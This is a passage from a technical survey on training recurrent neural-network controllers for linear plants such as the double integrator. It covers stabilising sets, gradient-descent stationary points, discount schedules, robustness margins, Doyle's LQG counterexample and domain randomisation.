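The stabilising two-unit networks for the double integrator form two disconnected pieces, distinguished by the sign of det[m, Wm]. The determinant cannot be zero for these networks, because the readings could then drive only one direction of hidden activity and a single unit could replace both, yet no one-unit network stabilises the double integrator. Swapping the labels of the two hidden units reverses the sign and so moves a network to the other piece.

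These results also cover networks that act on the current reading. The substitution W′ = W + mCBzᵀ turns their joint matrix into the one for a network that acts on the previous reading and controls a plant with sensor matrix CA instead of C. The substitution is reversible, so the two stabilising sets have the same number of pieces. The only extra requirement is that the plant remains observable through CA, which is true if A is invertible.

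Adding a spare unit connects the separate pieces of the set of stabilising networks. For the scalar plant, take two units with W = 0, m = (cos θ, sin θ) and z = −0.75(cos θ, sin θ). As θ goes from 0 to π, the first unit's weights change from m = 1, z = −0.75 to m = −1, z = 0.75, while the overlap zᵀm stays at −0.75 and the spectral radius at 0.87. The pieces are also connected for any other plant when N exceeds n. If flipping a unit's sign always moved a network to a different piece, a network with an idle, stable unit would have to lie in both pieces, because flipping that unit's sign leaves the network unchanged. Disconnected pieces therefore do not obstruct training for a network of 100 units and a plant with two states.

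### Where gradient descent can stop

Inside the stabilising set, gradient descent can stop only at a stationary point, where the slope of the cost is zero. Zheng and colleagues study these points for the average cost of the LQG problem (the LQG cost). Their main theorem concerns minimal networks, in which the readings can drive every pattern of hidden activity and every pattern eventually affects the force. No network with fewer units would produce the same forces from the same readings.

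The theorem states that when N = n, every minimal stationary point is globally optimal. Each such point is the LQG controller written in some set of hidden coordinates. Any suboptimal stationary point is therefore non-minimal.

Such suboptimal points are easy to construct. If a smaller network is at a stationary point of its own cost, adding units that receive no input, send no output and have stable recurrent weights among themselves gives a larger network that is also at a stationary point. Flipping the signs of the added units leaves the larger network unchanged, so the slope of the cost along any weight connecting them to the rest equals its own negative and is therefore zero. The weights among the added units do not affect the cost.

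If the plant is stable by itself, the simplest example is a network with m = 0 and z = 0, which applies no control. In a scalar example from Zheng and colleagues, this point is a saddle because the cost falls if m and z grow with opposite signs and rises if they grow with the same sign. Gradient methods usually escape saddles of this kind. In another of their examples, all second derivatives are zero, so the standard results on escaping saddles do not apply.

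The optimum can be non-minimal. For one two-state plant in the paper, the LQG controller reduces to the transfer function −2/(s + 3), which needs only one state. No minimal stationary point exists for this plant, so the theorem cannot be used to identify the optimum.

#### Networks with more units than the plant has states

The theorem's test fails for every network with more units than the plant has states (N > n). At a stationary point, the gradient equations require the product of two N×N covariance-like matrices to equal a matrix that passes through the plant's n states and so has rank at most n. For a minimal network, both N×N matrices are invertible, so their product has rank N. Every stationary point with N > n is therefore non-minimal, and checking for minimality cannot distinguish the good ones from the bad.

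A modified test still works. It first removes all hidden activity that the readings cannot drive or that never affects the force. The reduced network applies the same forces and is also at a stationary point. If it has exactly n states, the theorem applies and the original network is optimal. If it has fewer, the network may be stuck at the best controller of a lower order. In real training, the number of remaining states depends on the threshold for treating a value as zero, since gradient descent never reaches the stationary point exactly and small weights are rarely zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking whether the relevant singular values are clearly above zero, but they leave a rigorous justification to future work.

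#### Costs that count the first steps

Unlike the LQG cost, Ger and Barak's loss depends on the early motion. *On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control* (Duan, Cao and colleagues, 2022) analyses an infinite-horizon cost that also depends on it, with the initial hidden state drawn from a fixed distribution and correlated with the plant's initial state. If the matrix of these correlations is invertible, the cost has at most one stationary point at which all hidden activity affects the force. Changing the hidden coordinates can then change the cost, because the distribution of initial hidden states stays fixed. If every episode instead starts from h = 0, as in Ger and Barak's task, changing coordinates leaves the cost unchanged, so each optimum again belongs to a continuous family.

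The initial state also affects whether the observer and the feedback gain can be designed separately. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Observer-based Dynamic Linear Quadratic Control*, show that combining the standard feedback gain with the observer that has the smallest accumulated estimation error generally does not give a stationary point. In one example, tuning the two together lowered the cost from 25.44 to 25.17. The standard pair is stationary if the initial estimate is uncorrelated with its own error. An estimate that always starts at zero meets this condition, so gradient descent would not move such a controller away from the separate design.

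#### Slow convergence

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent converges. A common way to prove convergence is to show that the cost is coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the stabilising set or go to infinity. Descent then stays in a bounded region away from the edge. The LQG cost is not coercive. Multiplying m by a large number and dividing z by it leaves the cost unchanged, so the weights can grow without limit while the cost stays finite. The cost can also stay finite as the weights approach the edge. In one of Zheng and colleagues' continuous-time examples, the hidden unit is a pure integrator with input weight −ε and output weight ε. As ε goes to zero, the cost tends to ½, but in the limit the integrator is disconnected from the plant and the loop is no longer stable.

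Their experiments show that gradient descent can be slow even from a stable start. On a standard unstable plant with two states, gradient descent on all the weights failed to converge within 10,000 iterations from any of four starting points. Descent on a reduced set of four weights, which removes the freedom to choose coordinates, converged to the optimum. On two other plants, the reduced version also stalled, but both versions converged within a few hundred iterations when started near the optimum.

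At the optimum for one of these plants, which looks ordinary, the smallest curvature of the cost is less than two millionths of the largest, even after excluding the directions that only change coordinates. A step size small enough to avoid diverging in the steepest direction therefore makes almost no progress in the flattest.

### The cost outside the set

Gradient descent cannot use the infinite-horizon cost if the closed loop is unstable at the start of training. A growing mode adds ever larger terms to the sum, so the cost is infinite and has no gradient.

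A finite episode always has a finite loss, but the loss is extremely steep where the loop is unstable. With ρ = 1.1, a squared error grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, over 50 steps. The slope of this factor with respect to ρ is about 1.25 million, compared with 0.003 at ρ = 0.9. Raising ρ from 1.10 to 1.11 multiplies the final squared error by 2.5. No single step size suits both regions, since one small enough for the unstable region would barely move the weights in the stable one.

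The usual remedy for very large gradients is to clip them, which limits the size of each update. Clipping preserves the gradient's direction, but in an unstable loop that direction comes mostly from the episodes that happen to excite the growing mode most strongly.

A low finite-episode cost also does not guarantee stability, as the best position-only controller in the previous section showed.

### Raising the discount factor

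Discounting offers a more systematic way in from an unstable start. It multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Since the cost is quadratic, this is the same as multiplying the state by γ^{t/2}. The rescaled state follows

s̃_{t+1} = √γ P s̃_t,

so the discounted cost is finite when √γ ρ(P) < 1. With a small enough γ, even a network that applies no force has a finite cost and a useful gradient. The method then proceeds as follows:

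1. Start with zero control and choose γ below 1/ρ(A)².
2. Run gradient descent on the discounted cost until the gradient is small.
3. Raise γ by an amount that keeps the cost finite for the present controller.
4. Repeat the last two steps until γ reaches 1. At that point the controller stabilises the original plant.

The cost itself gives a safe size for each increase. Let M be the closed-loop matrix and V the matrix for which xᵀVx is the discounted cost from state x. Then V = Q′ + γMᵀVM, where Q′ collects the cost of a single step. If Q′ is at least ℓI and J is the trace of V, then

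γMᵀVM = V − Q′ ≤ (1 − ℓ/J)V.

It follows that γρ(M)² ≤ 1 − ℓ/J, so the cost stays finite for any new discount factor below γJ/(J − ℓ). The lower the cost J, the more the discount factor can be increased. A controller close to instability has a high cost, so it allows only a small increase.

Suppose a plain gain, u_t = −kx_t, controls the scalar plant with a = 1.5, and the cost per step is x² + u². The initial γ must be below 1/2.25 = 0.444. In the table, γ starts at 0.4 and then rises by 90% of the permitted relative increase.

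| Point in the procedure | γ | k | Discounted cost J | Closed-loop eigenvalue | Limit for the next γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.444 |
| After the first descent | 0.4 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.8 |
| After the second descent | 0.76 | 0.978 | 2.47 | 0.522 | 1.28 |

The loop is already stable after the first descent, but the cost at γ = 0.4 is not enough to prove it. After the second descent, the limit exceeds 1, which proves that the loop is stable.

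If a recurrent network starts with m and z both at zero, it is at the stationary point described above, and gradient descent cannot change its weights. Starting with only the readout z at zero avoids this, because the control is still zero but the gradient can make z grow. Discounting also removes the need to choose between the two pieces of the scalar example. While γ is below 0.444, the damped plant is stable and the set of weights that stabilise it is connected. The set splits when γ passes 0.444, and the weights end up in whichever piece they have moved towards.

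#### Learning without a model

In *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026) apply this method to plants with unknown A, B and C. Their controller, u_t = −Ky_t, is memoryless. To estimate a gradient, they change K slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, run the plant with each version from the same starting state, and compare the costs.

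Earlier versions of the method assumed that the controller measures the whole state. The cost then has a property called gradient dominance, which means that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal cost. Output feedback generally lacks this property, so Zhang and colleagues can only guarantee that each descent reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε. They prove that the procedure nevertheless ends with a stabilising K, with high probability, under these conditions:

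- Some memoryless gain stabilises the plant.
- The starting states are random, bounded and equally spread in all directions.
- The designer knows upper bounds on ρ(A) and on the norms of B and C.
- A single finite bound J̄ limits the discounted cost at every point where descent might stop, for all values of γ up to 1.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because it rules out in advance the possibility that descent stalls ever closer to instability. Zhang and colleagues verify it for a narrow class of single-input plants with a symmetric A and one unstable eigenvalue. For n_u inputs and n_y outputs, the required number of runs is

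log ρ(A) · O(n_u² n_y² / ε⁴) · poly(‖A‖, ‖B‖, ‖Q‖, ‖R‖, J̄),

where Q and R are the cost weights on state and force.

The polynomial has very large constants. In the three-state example, the theorem's formulas require more than 10¹⁵ pairs of runs for each gradient estimate. The experiment used 40 pairs and still stabilised the plant in all 20 repetitions. The method also stabilised a linearised cart and pole that does not meet the sufficient conditions for a finite J̄. The theorem therefore explains why the method can work, but it is not a useful guide to how much data the method needs.

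The double integrator violates the first condition because no memoryless gain on position stabilises it. The exact rule would keep raising γ, but γ would never reach 1. Zhang and colleagues leave controllers with memory to future work.

### Replacing the hidden state with a record of the past

A controller can also have memory without having any recurrent weights to learn. Sadamoto and Tanaka (2025), in *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input–Output-History Representation*, store the last L inputs and outputs and make the force a weighted sum of them. For the double integrator L = 2 is enough. The two previous readings and forces determine the present position and velocity, so full-state feedback with gains k₁ and k₂ becomes

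u_t = −(2k₁ + k₂)y_{t−1} + (k₁ + k₂)y_{t−2} − k₂u_{t−1} − (k₁ + k₂)u_{t−2}.

Training a controller in this form adjusts four numbers and requires no choice of coordinates for the hidden state. Any linear dynamic controller whose state can be recovered from L successive outputs has an equivalent in this form, and a simple formula converts the learned weights back into a recurrent controller.

The cost is still not coercive in general. Sadamoto and Tanaka fix this by adding noise of small variance ε to every stored value in the model they train on. The noise excites every mode, so the cost grows without limit near the edge of the stabilising set, assuming that eigenvalues do not merge or split as they reach the unit circle. Gradient descent with a small enough step then converges to a stationary point of the modified cost, where the gradient of the original LQG cost is at most proportional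 to ε.

This is a proof of convergence, which the results on recurrent weights lack, but it assumes a known plant and a stabilising start, and it does not guarantee that the limit is optimal. In simulations with a three-state plant, training reached the LQG controller from all 20 random stabilising starts. With L = 4, the controller had one more state than it needed, and training reduced the extra state's contribution to zero. This suggests that extra memory can be harmless, though the evidence comes from a single plant.

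### Guarantees still missing for recurrent networks

The history method and the discount method each supply what the other lacks, and in principle they can be combined. If the stored inputs and outputs count as part of the plant, a controller that weights them is memoryless, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to the enlarged plant. A long enough record ensures that a stabilising gain exists, which solves the problem with the double integrator. Neither paper works out this combination. Each run would have to start from a randomised record, and someone would still have to show that J̄ is finite. The number of outputs in the bound would also grow with L.

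Even this combination would train weights applied to a record of the past instead of the recurrent weights W, m and z. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent on the recurrent weights converges to a stationary point, and whether the cost has local minima that are not global. A proof that every local minimum is global would help most with oversized networks, for which the test based on minimality fails.

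In practice, researchers train on finite episodes with clipped gradients from an unstable start, as in Ger and Barak's experiments. None of the theorems above covers this procedure, and the evidence that it works is experimental. No theorem bounds the length of the plateau.

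## How much model error and delay a stable loop tolerates

The eigenvalues computed so far are correct only if the plant's equations are exact. A real mass may be heavier than the simulated one, and a real sensor's readings may arrive late. The spectral radius gives the long-run decay rate if the equations are right, but it does not show how large an error would make the loop unstable. Controller 2 from the section on rank-one networks tolerates far less error than controller 1, even though its spectral radius is smaller (ρ = 0 versus ρ = 2/3).

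### An error in the plant's gain

Suppose each unit of force moves the mass f times as much as the model predicts, so that B becomes fB. This multiplies d and q by f in the cubic for the double integrator. The factor p stays the same because it describes the network's own memory.

For controller 1 the cubic becomes

λ³ − 2λ² + (1 + f/3)λ − 8f/27.

Since p = 0, the earlier condition on the spring and damper applies, and it reads f/27 < (8f/27)(1 − 8f/27). The loop is therefore stable for 0 < f < 189/64, or about 2.95. For controller 2 the cubic is

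λ³ + 3(f − 1)λ − 2(f − 1),

and the Jury test gives 0.8 < f < 1.25. At the lower limit an eigenvalue reaches −1, and at the upper limit a complex pair reaches the unit circle.

| Gain factor f | ρ, controller 1 | ρ, controller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.83 |

A gain error of 1% raises controller 2's spectral radius from 0 to 0.29. Repeated eigenvalues are this sensitive because a change of size ε in the coefficients moves a triple root by roughly the cube root of ε. Controller 1 also has a triple root, closer to the unit circle, but it applies much smaller weights to its readings, so the same gain error changes the coefficients of its cubic only about a seventh to a ninth as much. A 10% error removes most of controller 2's speed advantage.

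### A late reading

An extra step of delay between the reading and the force adds a factor of λ to the characteristic equation:

λ(λ − 1)²(λ − p) = d(λ − p) + q.

Controller 1 remains stable with one step of delay (ρ = 0.88). A second step of delay raises ρ to 0.99, and a third makes the loop unstable. With controller 2, one step of delay gives ρ = 2.34, so the motion more than doubles at every time step. Controller 2 applies large forces, which stabilize the loop only if each one arrives in time to cancel the effect of the previous one.

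### Growth before decay

Even with an exact model, a stable loop can first amplify a disturbance. Write ‖M‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix M can lengthen a vector. If P has a full set of eigenvectors, collected as the columns of V, then Pᵗ = VΛᵗV⁻¹, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. It follows that

‖Pᵗ‖ ≤ κ(V)ρᵗ,  κ(V) = ‖V‖·‖V⁻¹‖.

The condition number κ(V) is 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors of equal length and grows without limit as two of them become parallel.

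With full-state feedback gains k₁ = 0.038 and k₂ = 0.39, the double integrator has eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.80, with eigenvectors (1, −0.19) and (1, −0.20). A mass at the target with velocity 1 has the state (0, 1), which equals 100 times the first eigenvector minus 100 times the second. The position components of these two terms cancel at first, but the terms decay at slightly different rates, so after five steps the position is 100(0.81⁵ − 0.80⁵) = 2.1.

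Here κ(V) is about 208, so the bound allows growth by a factor of 72 at step five, but ‖P⁵‖ is actually about 2.2. A large condition number therefore indicates that growth is possible without showing how large it is. Computing ‖Pᵗ‖ for the first few dozen values of t gives the actual worst case.

For controller 2 the bound does not apply, because its three zero eigenvalues share a single eigenvector and V has no inverse. In the coordinates of position, velocity and memory, its loop has the matrix

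M = [[1, 1, 0], [−3, 1, 1], [8, 0, −2]].

M³ is zero, but M² lengthens some states by a factor of 12.7. If a mass starts at rest at position 1 with an empty memory, the state is (1, −3, 8) after one application of M, (−2, 2, −8) after two and zero after three. The position goes from 1 to −2 before it settles at zero.

The empty memory causes the overshoot, as it did with the observers earlier. The first reading looks like a jump from 0 to 1, so the network responds to a velocity of 1 although the mass is at rest. With controller 2's equivalent gains of k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the force is −3 instead of the correct −1.

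### Gain, phase and disk margins

Engineers summarise the tolerance of a loop in a few standard numbers. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define them by inserting a factor f into the loop, with f = 1 for the exact model:

- The gain margins are the ends of the range of positive real f around 1 for which the loop stays stable.
- The phase margin is the largest angle φ such that every f = e^{−jθ} with |θ| < φ leaves the loop stable. Such a factor shifts an oscillation in time without changing its size, much as a delay does.
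- The disk margin covers both errors at once. In its symmetric form it is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is any complex number with |δ| < α.

The disk margin accounts for real plants differing from their models in gain and phase at the same time. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with a phase margin of 45° and gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1, but a small combined error makes it unstable. They warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve the gain and phase margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors. The warning applies to recurrent networks with 100 units, which form such a class.

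All three margins can be computed from the joint matrix. The first step is to confirm that ρ(P) < 1, because the transfer functions used below can miss an unstable mode that cancels. For the gain margins, replace B by fB wherever it occurs in P and search for the values of f at which ρ(P) reaches 1. For the other two, add a small test signal to the force and compute the response of the total force to it:

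S(λ) = 1 + [0, zᵀ](λI − P)⁻¹[B; mCB].

This is the sensitivity function, and it equals 1/(1 − GH) for the plant and network transfer functions G and H. In discrete time the relevant values are λ = e^{jω} for ω from 0 to π. The disk margin is

α = 1/max|S(e^{jω}) − ½|.

The phase margin is the smallest angle between GH = 1 − 1/S and the positive real axis at frequencies where |GH| = 1. A disk margin of α guarantees stability for pure gain errors between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and its reciprocal, and for pure phase errors up to 2·arctan(α/2).

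| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margins | 0 and 2.95 | 0.80 and 1.25 |
| Phase margin | 42° | 12° |
| Whole steps of extra delay tolerated | 2 | 0 |
| Disk margin α | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gain range guaranteed by α | 0.46 to 2.17 | 0.81 to 1.23 |

For a nonlinear network, the same calculation applies to its linearisation at the target, in which each row of W and m is multiplied by the slope of that unit's activation function. A tanh network resting at h = 0 has slopes of 1, so W and m are unchanged. The resulting margins hold only for small deviations from the target. If the network has several outputs, checking them one at a time can overestimate how much error the loop tolerates. Seiler and colleagues extend the disk margin to simultaneous errors in all outputs.

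### Doyle's counterexample

In continuous time, the optimal linear-quadratic controller with full state measurement has provably good margins. John Doyle showed in a 1978 paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, that this protection disappears once an observer has to estimate the state. His example is the unstable plant

ẋ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]x + [0, 1]ᵀu,  y = x₁ + sensor noise.

The cost is s(x₁ + x₂)² + u². A random disturbance of intensity s pushes both states equally, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal gains are K = k[1, 1] and L = k[1, 1]ᵀ with k = 2 + √(4 + s).

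If the plant's input gain is f instead of 1, two coefficients of the loop's characteristic polynomial are 1 + (1 − f)k² and 2k − 4 + 2(f − 1)k². Stability requires both to be positive, so f must satisfy

1 − (k − 2)/k² < f < 1 + 1/k².

For s = 1000, k is 33.7 and the range is 0.972 to 1.0009. A gain error of one part in a thousand can make the optimal loop unstable. As s grows, both limits approach 1, so no single margin holds for all optimal observer-based controllers.

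One of the two sources of the fragility is a slow mode that adds almost nothing to the cost, because x₁ + x₂ is nearly zero along it. At s = 1000 the matrix A − BK has eigenvalues of −31.7 and −0.03. The second belongs to the slow mode and is close to the stability boundary. The observer has the same pair of eigenvalues.

The other source is the observer's use of its own force. With an exact model, the force cancels from the equation for the estimation error, and the separation principle holds. With a wrong gain the equation becomes

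ė = (A − LC)e + (f − 1)Bu,

so the force disturbs the estimate and the estimate determines the force. The strength of this new feedback path grows with k²(f − 1), and the slow modes have almost no stability to spare.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that each LQG loop still tolerates some error. Let N be the closed-loop matrix and let γ be any number between ρ(N) and 1. The loop stays stable if the errors in the estimated model and gains are at most (1 − γ)/(20Γτ), where Γ reflects the sizes of the matrices and τ is the smallest number with ‖Nᵗ‖ ≤ τγᵗ for all t. The tolerance therefore depends on both how fast ‖Nᵗ‖ decays and how much it grows early on. No single positive tolerance works for every s in Doyle's family.

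### Learned controllers inherit the fragility

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learned controller has the same weakness. They discretised Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 and s = 1000, and searched over linear controllers with two internal states, which amount to two-unit linear recurrent networks. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. To save computation, they calculated the cost and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulations.

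| Controller | Cost | Gain margins | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 and 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Best learned | 148,800 | 0.9633 and 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The learned controller is slightly more robust than the optimal one only because the search stopped before reaching the optimum. A gain increase of 1.1% still makes its loop unstable, and further training towards the optimum would narrow its margins. In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the learned controllers had one state fewer than the optimal controller and so could not reproduce it exactly, but some were still nearly as fragile. Over 25 trials, the largest gain increase for which their disk margins guaranteed stability ranged from 1.3% to 31%, compared with 0.9% for the optimal controller.

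The same risk applies to a recurrent network trained to low cost on one exact simulator, because the loss contains no term for errors in that simulator. The main loss that Ger and Barak use has no force penalty, and it is less than half as large for controller 2, the fragile one, as for controller 1 when both are treated as linear and start from h = 0. Nothing in this loss would therefore stop training at controller 1, which has the wider margins. The risk depends on the plant and the cost, and only calculating a particular network's margins shows whether it is fragile.

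More data from the real plant reduces the model error, but fragile problems need a great deal of it. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, derive a lower limit on the excess cost of any method that turns N recorded trajectories into a linear controller. For sufficiently large N, the worst-case excess cost among plants close to the given one is at least

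¼·tr(H·F⁻¹)/N.

Here H measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the unknown parameters, and the Fisher information F measures how much information one trajectory provides about them. The limit also applies to controllers whose memory is a stack of past readings.

In their discrete-time version of Doyle's example, the sensor noise and the force penalty both equal σ, and the input gain is unknown. The controller and observer each have an eigenvalue near 1 − √σ. An error in the input gain couples these two modes into a block that is missing one eigenvector, like the one in controller 2. H therefore grows as σ^{−3/2}, although the optimal cost stays finite. Reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by about 1,000. Lee and colleagues find the same growth rate for a plant that is stable by itself. They also show that in discrete time even the optimal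 controller with full state measurement can have an arbitrarily small upper gain margin.

### Training over varied plants

A direct remedy is to vary the plant during training. Roboticists use this method, called domain randomisation, to prepare controllers trained in simulation for real machines. Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the force by 1 + δ, drawing δ uniformly from −b to b each time they collected training data. On Doyle's example, they raised b from 0 to 0.4 and ran the training 20 times at each level. As b increased, the controllers became more robust (larger disk margins) but performed worse (higher costs).

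Random disturbances from outside the loop do not have this effect. Increasing the process noise in Doyle's example reduced the margins, because the optimal observer then corrects its estimate more strongly after each reading. Unlike noise, a gain error has an effect proportional to the force, and that effect feeds back through the loop.

For the double integrator, varying the gain by 30% would expose controller 2's instability. At f = 1.3, the plant's motion under controller 2 grows about 45-fold in 50 steps and dominates the average loss, while controller 1 keeps the plant stable. Varying the gain alone does not test tolerance to delay, so the training plants should also include delayed readings.

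*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of designing a controller from an estimated model when the whole state is measured. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact, robust control optimises for the worst plant in a confidence region, and domain randomisation optimises average performance over that region. In a scalar example, the true plant has a = 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. With a high penalty on force, the certainty-equivalent gain is −0.0424, which leaves the real loop unstable, with an eigenvalue of 1.008. A gain designed for the largest a in the range from 0.3 to 1.8 keeps the closed-loop eigenvalue below 0.97 in absolute value for every plant in that range.

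Fujinami and colleagues simulated a three-state example with 500 random seeds. Domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the convergence rate of certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation's convergence rate is optimal for large data sets, but the evidence for its advantage with little data comes from the simulations.

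*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent on performance averaged over plants reaches the global optimum if the plants are similar enough. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) found that drawing new plants at every gradient step gives better and less variable controllers than reusing a fixed set.

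*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) uses a fixed set of sampled plants and chooses each step small enough to keep every sampled loop stable. In its example, one feedback gain controls 50 linearised pendulums whose masses and lengths vary by up to 25%. The method must start from a gain that already stabilises all 50. Its guarantee covers only the sampled plants. To cover the plants between them, a designer needs a stability certificate that holds over the whole range.

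These convergence results all concern a constant gain applied to the fully measured state. A recurrent network that measures only part of the state has the more difficult cost landscape described in the previous section, and averaging over plants does not remove those difficulties. The evidence for such networks is experimental, as in Venkataraman and Seiler's two examples.

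## Nonlinear, gated and adapting networks: when the eigenvalue test holds

The joint matrix P describes a loop exactly only when both the plant and the network are linear. Most trained controllers are nonlinear. Their units saturate, many have gates that change how long they retain information, and some keep learning while in use. An eigenvalue test still exists for many of these controllers, but passing it guarantees less than it does for a linear loop.

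### Testing a trained network

Take a linear plant and a network with a vector of biases b, so that h_{t+1} = φ(W h_t + m y_{t+1} + b). The test has five steps:

1. Find an equilibrium (x\*, h\*), a joint state that the loop maps to itself. It satisfies x\* = A x\* + Bzᵀh\* and h\* = φ(W h\* + mCx\* + b). Running the loop until it stops moving finds a stable equilibrium. Newton's method can also find unstable ones.
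2. Compute the slope of each unit's activation function at its equilibrium input, and put the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Form the joint Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of one step of the loop: J = [[A, Bzᵀ], [DmCA, D(W + mCBzᵀ)]].
4. Compute its spectral radius ρ(J).
5. Simulate the loop from starting states across the whole range in which the controller will work.

For a tanh network without biases, such as the one Ger and Barak define, J at the target is P, because the tanh slopes there are all 1. The feedback gains they fit to sampled trajectories can differ from the gains at the target, because tanh is flatter away from zero.

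When units have biases, their slopes can change the result of the eigenvalue test. Two tanh units can implement controller 1 from the section on rank-one networks. The first unit's activity is the tanh of the present reading, the second's is the tanh of the first unit's previous activity, and the readout weights are −1/3 and 8/27. If the second unit is given a bias, the mass's resting position moves to the point where the two units' contributions cancel, because the mass can rest only where the force is zero.

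| Bias | Resting position | Slopes of the two units | ρ(J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.953 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66, 0.57 | 1.005 |

The shift is large because controller 1 has a very weak spring. At the new resting position, both units have slopes below 1. The immediate reaction d passes through one unit and the memory term q passes through two, so q shrinks more and the loop loses damping. With a bias of 0.2, the equilibrium is unstable. If the slopes were 1, the spectral radius would be 0.667 in every row.

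### What the linearisation theorem guarantees

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves the theorem behind this procedure. If ρ(J) < 1, every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close and converges to it. If any eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle, the equilibrium is unstable.

The proof also shows what "close enough" depends on. Let s be the deviation from the equilibrium. When ρ(J) < 1, the equation JᵀQJ − Q = −I has a positive definite solution Q, and V(s) = sᵀQs is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step of the linear loop. The nonlinear loop adds a remainder g(s) to Js, so the change in V over one step becomes

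−‖s‖² + 2gᵀQJs + gᵀQg.

Near the equilibrium, g is small compared with s, so the first term dominates. If this expression is negative everywhere in a region {V(s) < c} except at s = 0, every trajectory that starts in the region returns to the equilibrium. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) calls such estimates conservative because the true region of recovery can be much larger. Simulation can show how much larger, but it doesn't prove recovery from untested starting states.

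If the largest eigenvalue lies exactly on the unit circle, the theorem does not determine whether the loop is stable. For example, with the plant x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, both u = −x³ and u = +x³ give a loop with an eigenvalue of 1 at zero, but small deviations decay under the first and grow under the second. The decay is slow, with x falling only as 1/√(2t).

The theorem also requires that the Jacobian exist. When a network of rectified linear units without biases is at rest, its units are at the kink of their activation functions, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. Near the target, such a loop switches between several linear systems, so no single matrix describes it.

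### Limits that a bounded force imposes

The force from a tanh network can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its readout weights. Suppose the plant is x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t and |u| ≤ 1. At x = 5, the plant's own growth adds 1 per step and the strongest opposing input removes 1, so the state can at best stay where it is. Beyond 5,

x_{t+1} − 5 ≥ 1.2(x_t − 5),

and the excess grows by at least 20% per step under any controller. The same holds below −5.

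The local eigenvalues do not show how far from zero the state can start and still return. For the plant x₊ = 1.2x + u, the rule u = −1.2x, with u limited to ±1, gives a local eigenvalue of 0. The state reaches zero in 22 steps from x = 4.9, but from x = 5.1 it passes 900 within 50 steps.

*Controllability properties and invariance pressure for linear discrete-time systems* (2019) gives the general rule that, with bounded inputs, a controllable plant can be steered to zero from every state exactly when it has no eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Both eigenvalues of the double integrator equal 1, so a bounded force can bring the mass back from any distance, although a particular controller may not do so.

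Yang, Stoorvogel and Saberi, in *Global stabilization of the discrete-time double integrator*, settled this for feedback from position and velocity with the force cut off at ±1. The gains k₁ and k₂ must lie in the stable triangle from the first section, 0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2. Within it, the mass returns from every starting state if k₂ > 1.5k₁, but oscillates endlessly from some starting states if k₂ < 1.5k₁. The line k₂ = 1.5k₁ cuts the triangle into two equal areas, so half of the locally stabilising gains fail globally, whereas in continuous time all locally stabilising gains also work globally.

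The gains k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.2 have a local spectral radius of 0.89 but belong to the failing half. From position 1.5 and velocity −3, the mass moves through the positions

1.5, −1.5, −3.5, −4.5, −4.5, −3.5, −1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5

and then repeats them forever. The second state on this cycle has position −1.5 and velocity −2, which is within the range of starting states that Ger and Barak use. A tanh network also saturates inside, not only at its output, so the condition k₂ > 1.5k₁ does not carry over to it directly. Simulating from large starting states is the practical check.

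### The Kalman conjecture

Limiting the force has the same effect at each moment as multiplying the gains by some factor between 0 and 1. The gains (1, 1.2) stay inside the stable triangle when multiplied by any constant nonzero factor in that range, so the loop is stable for each such factor. It can still oscillate if the factor changes during the motion.

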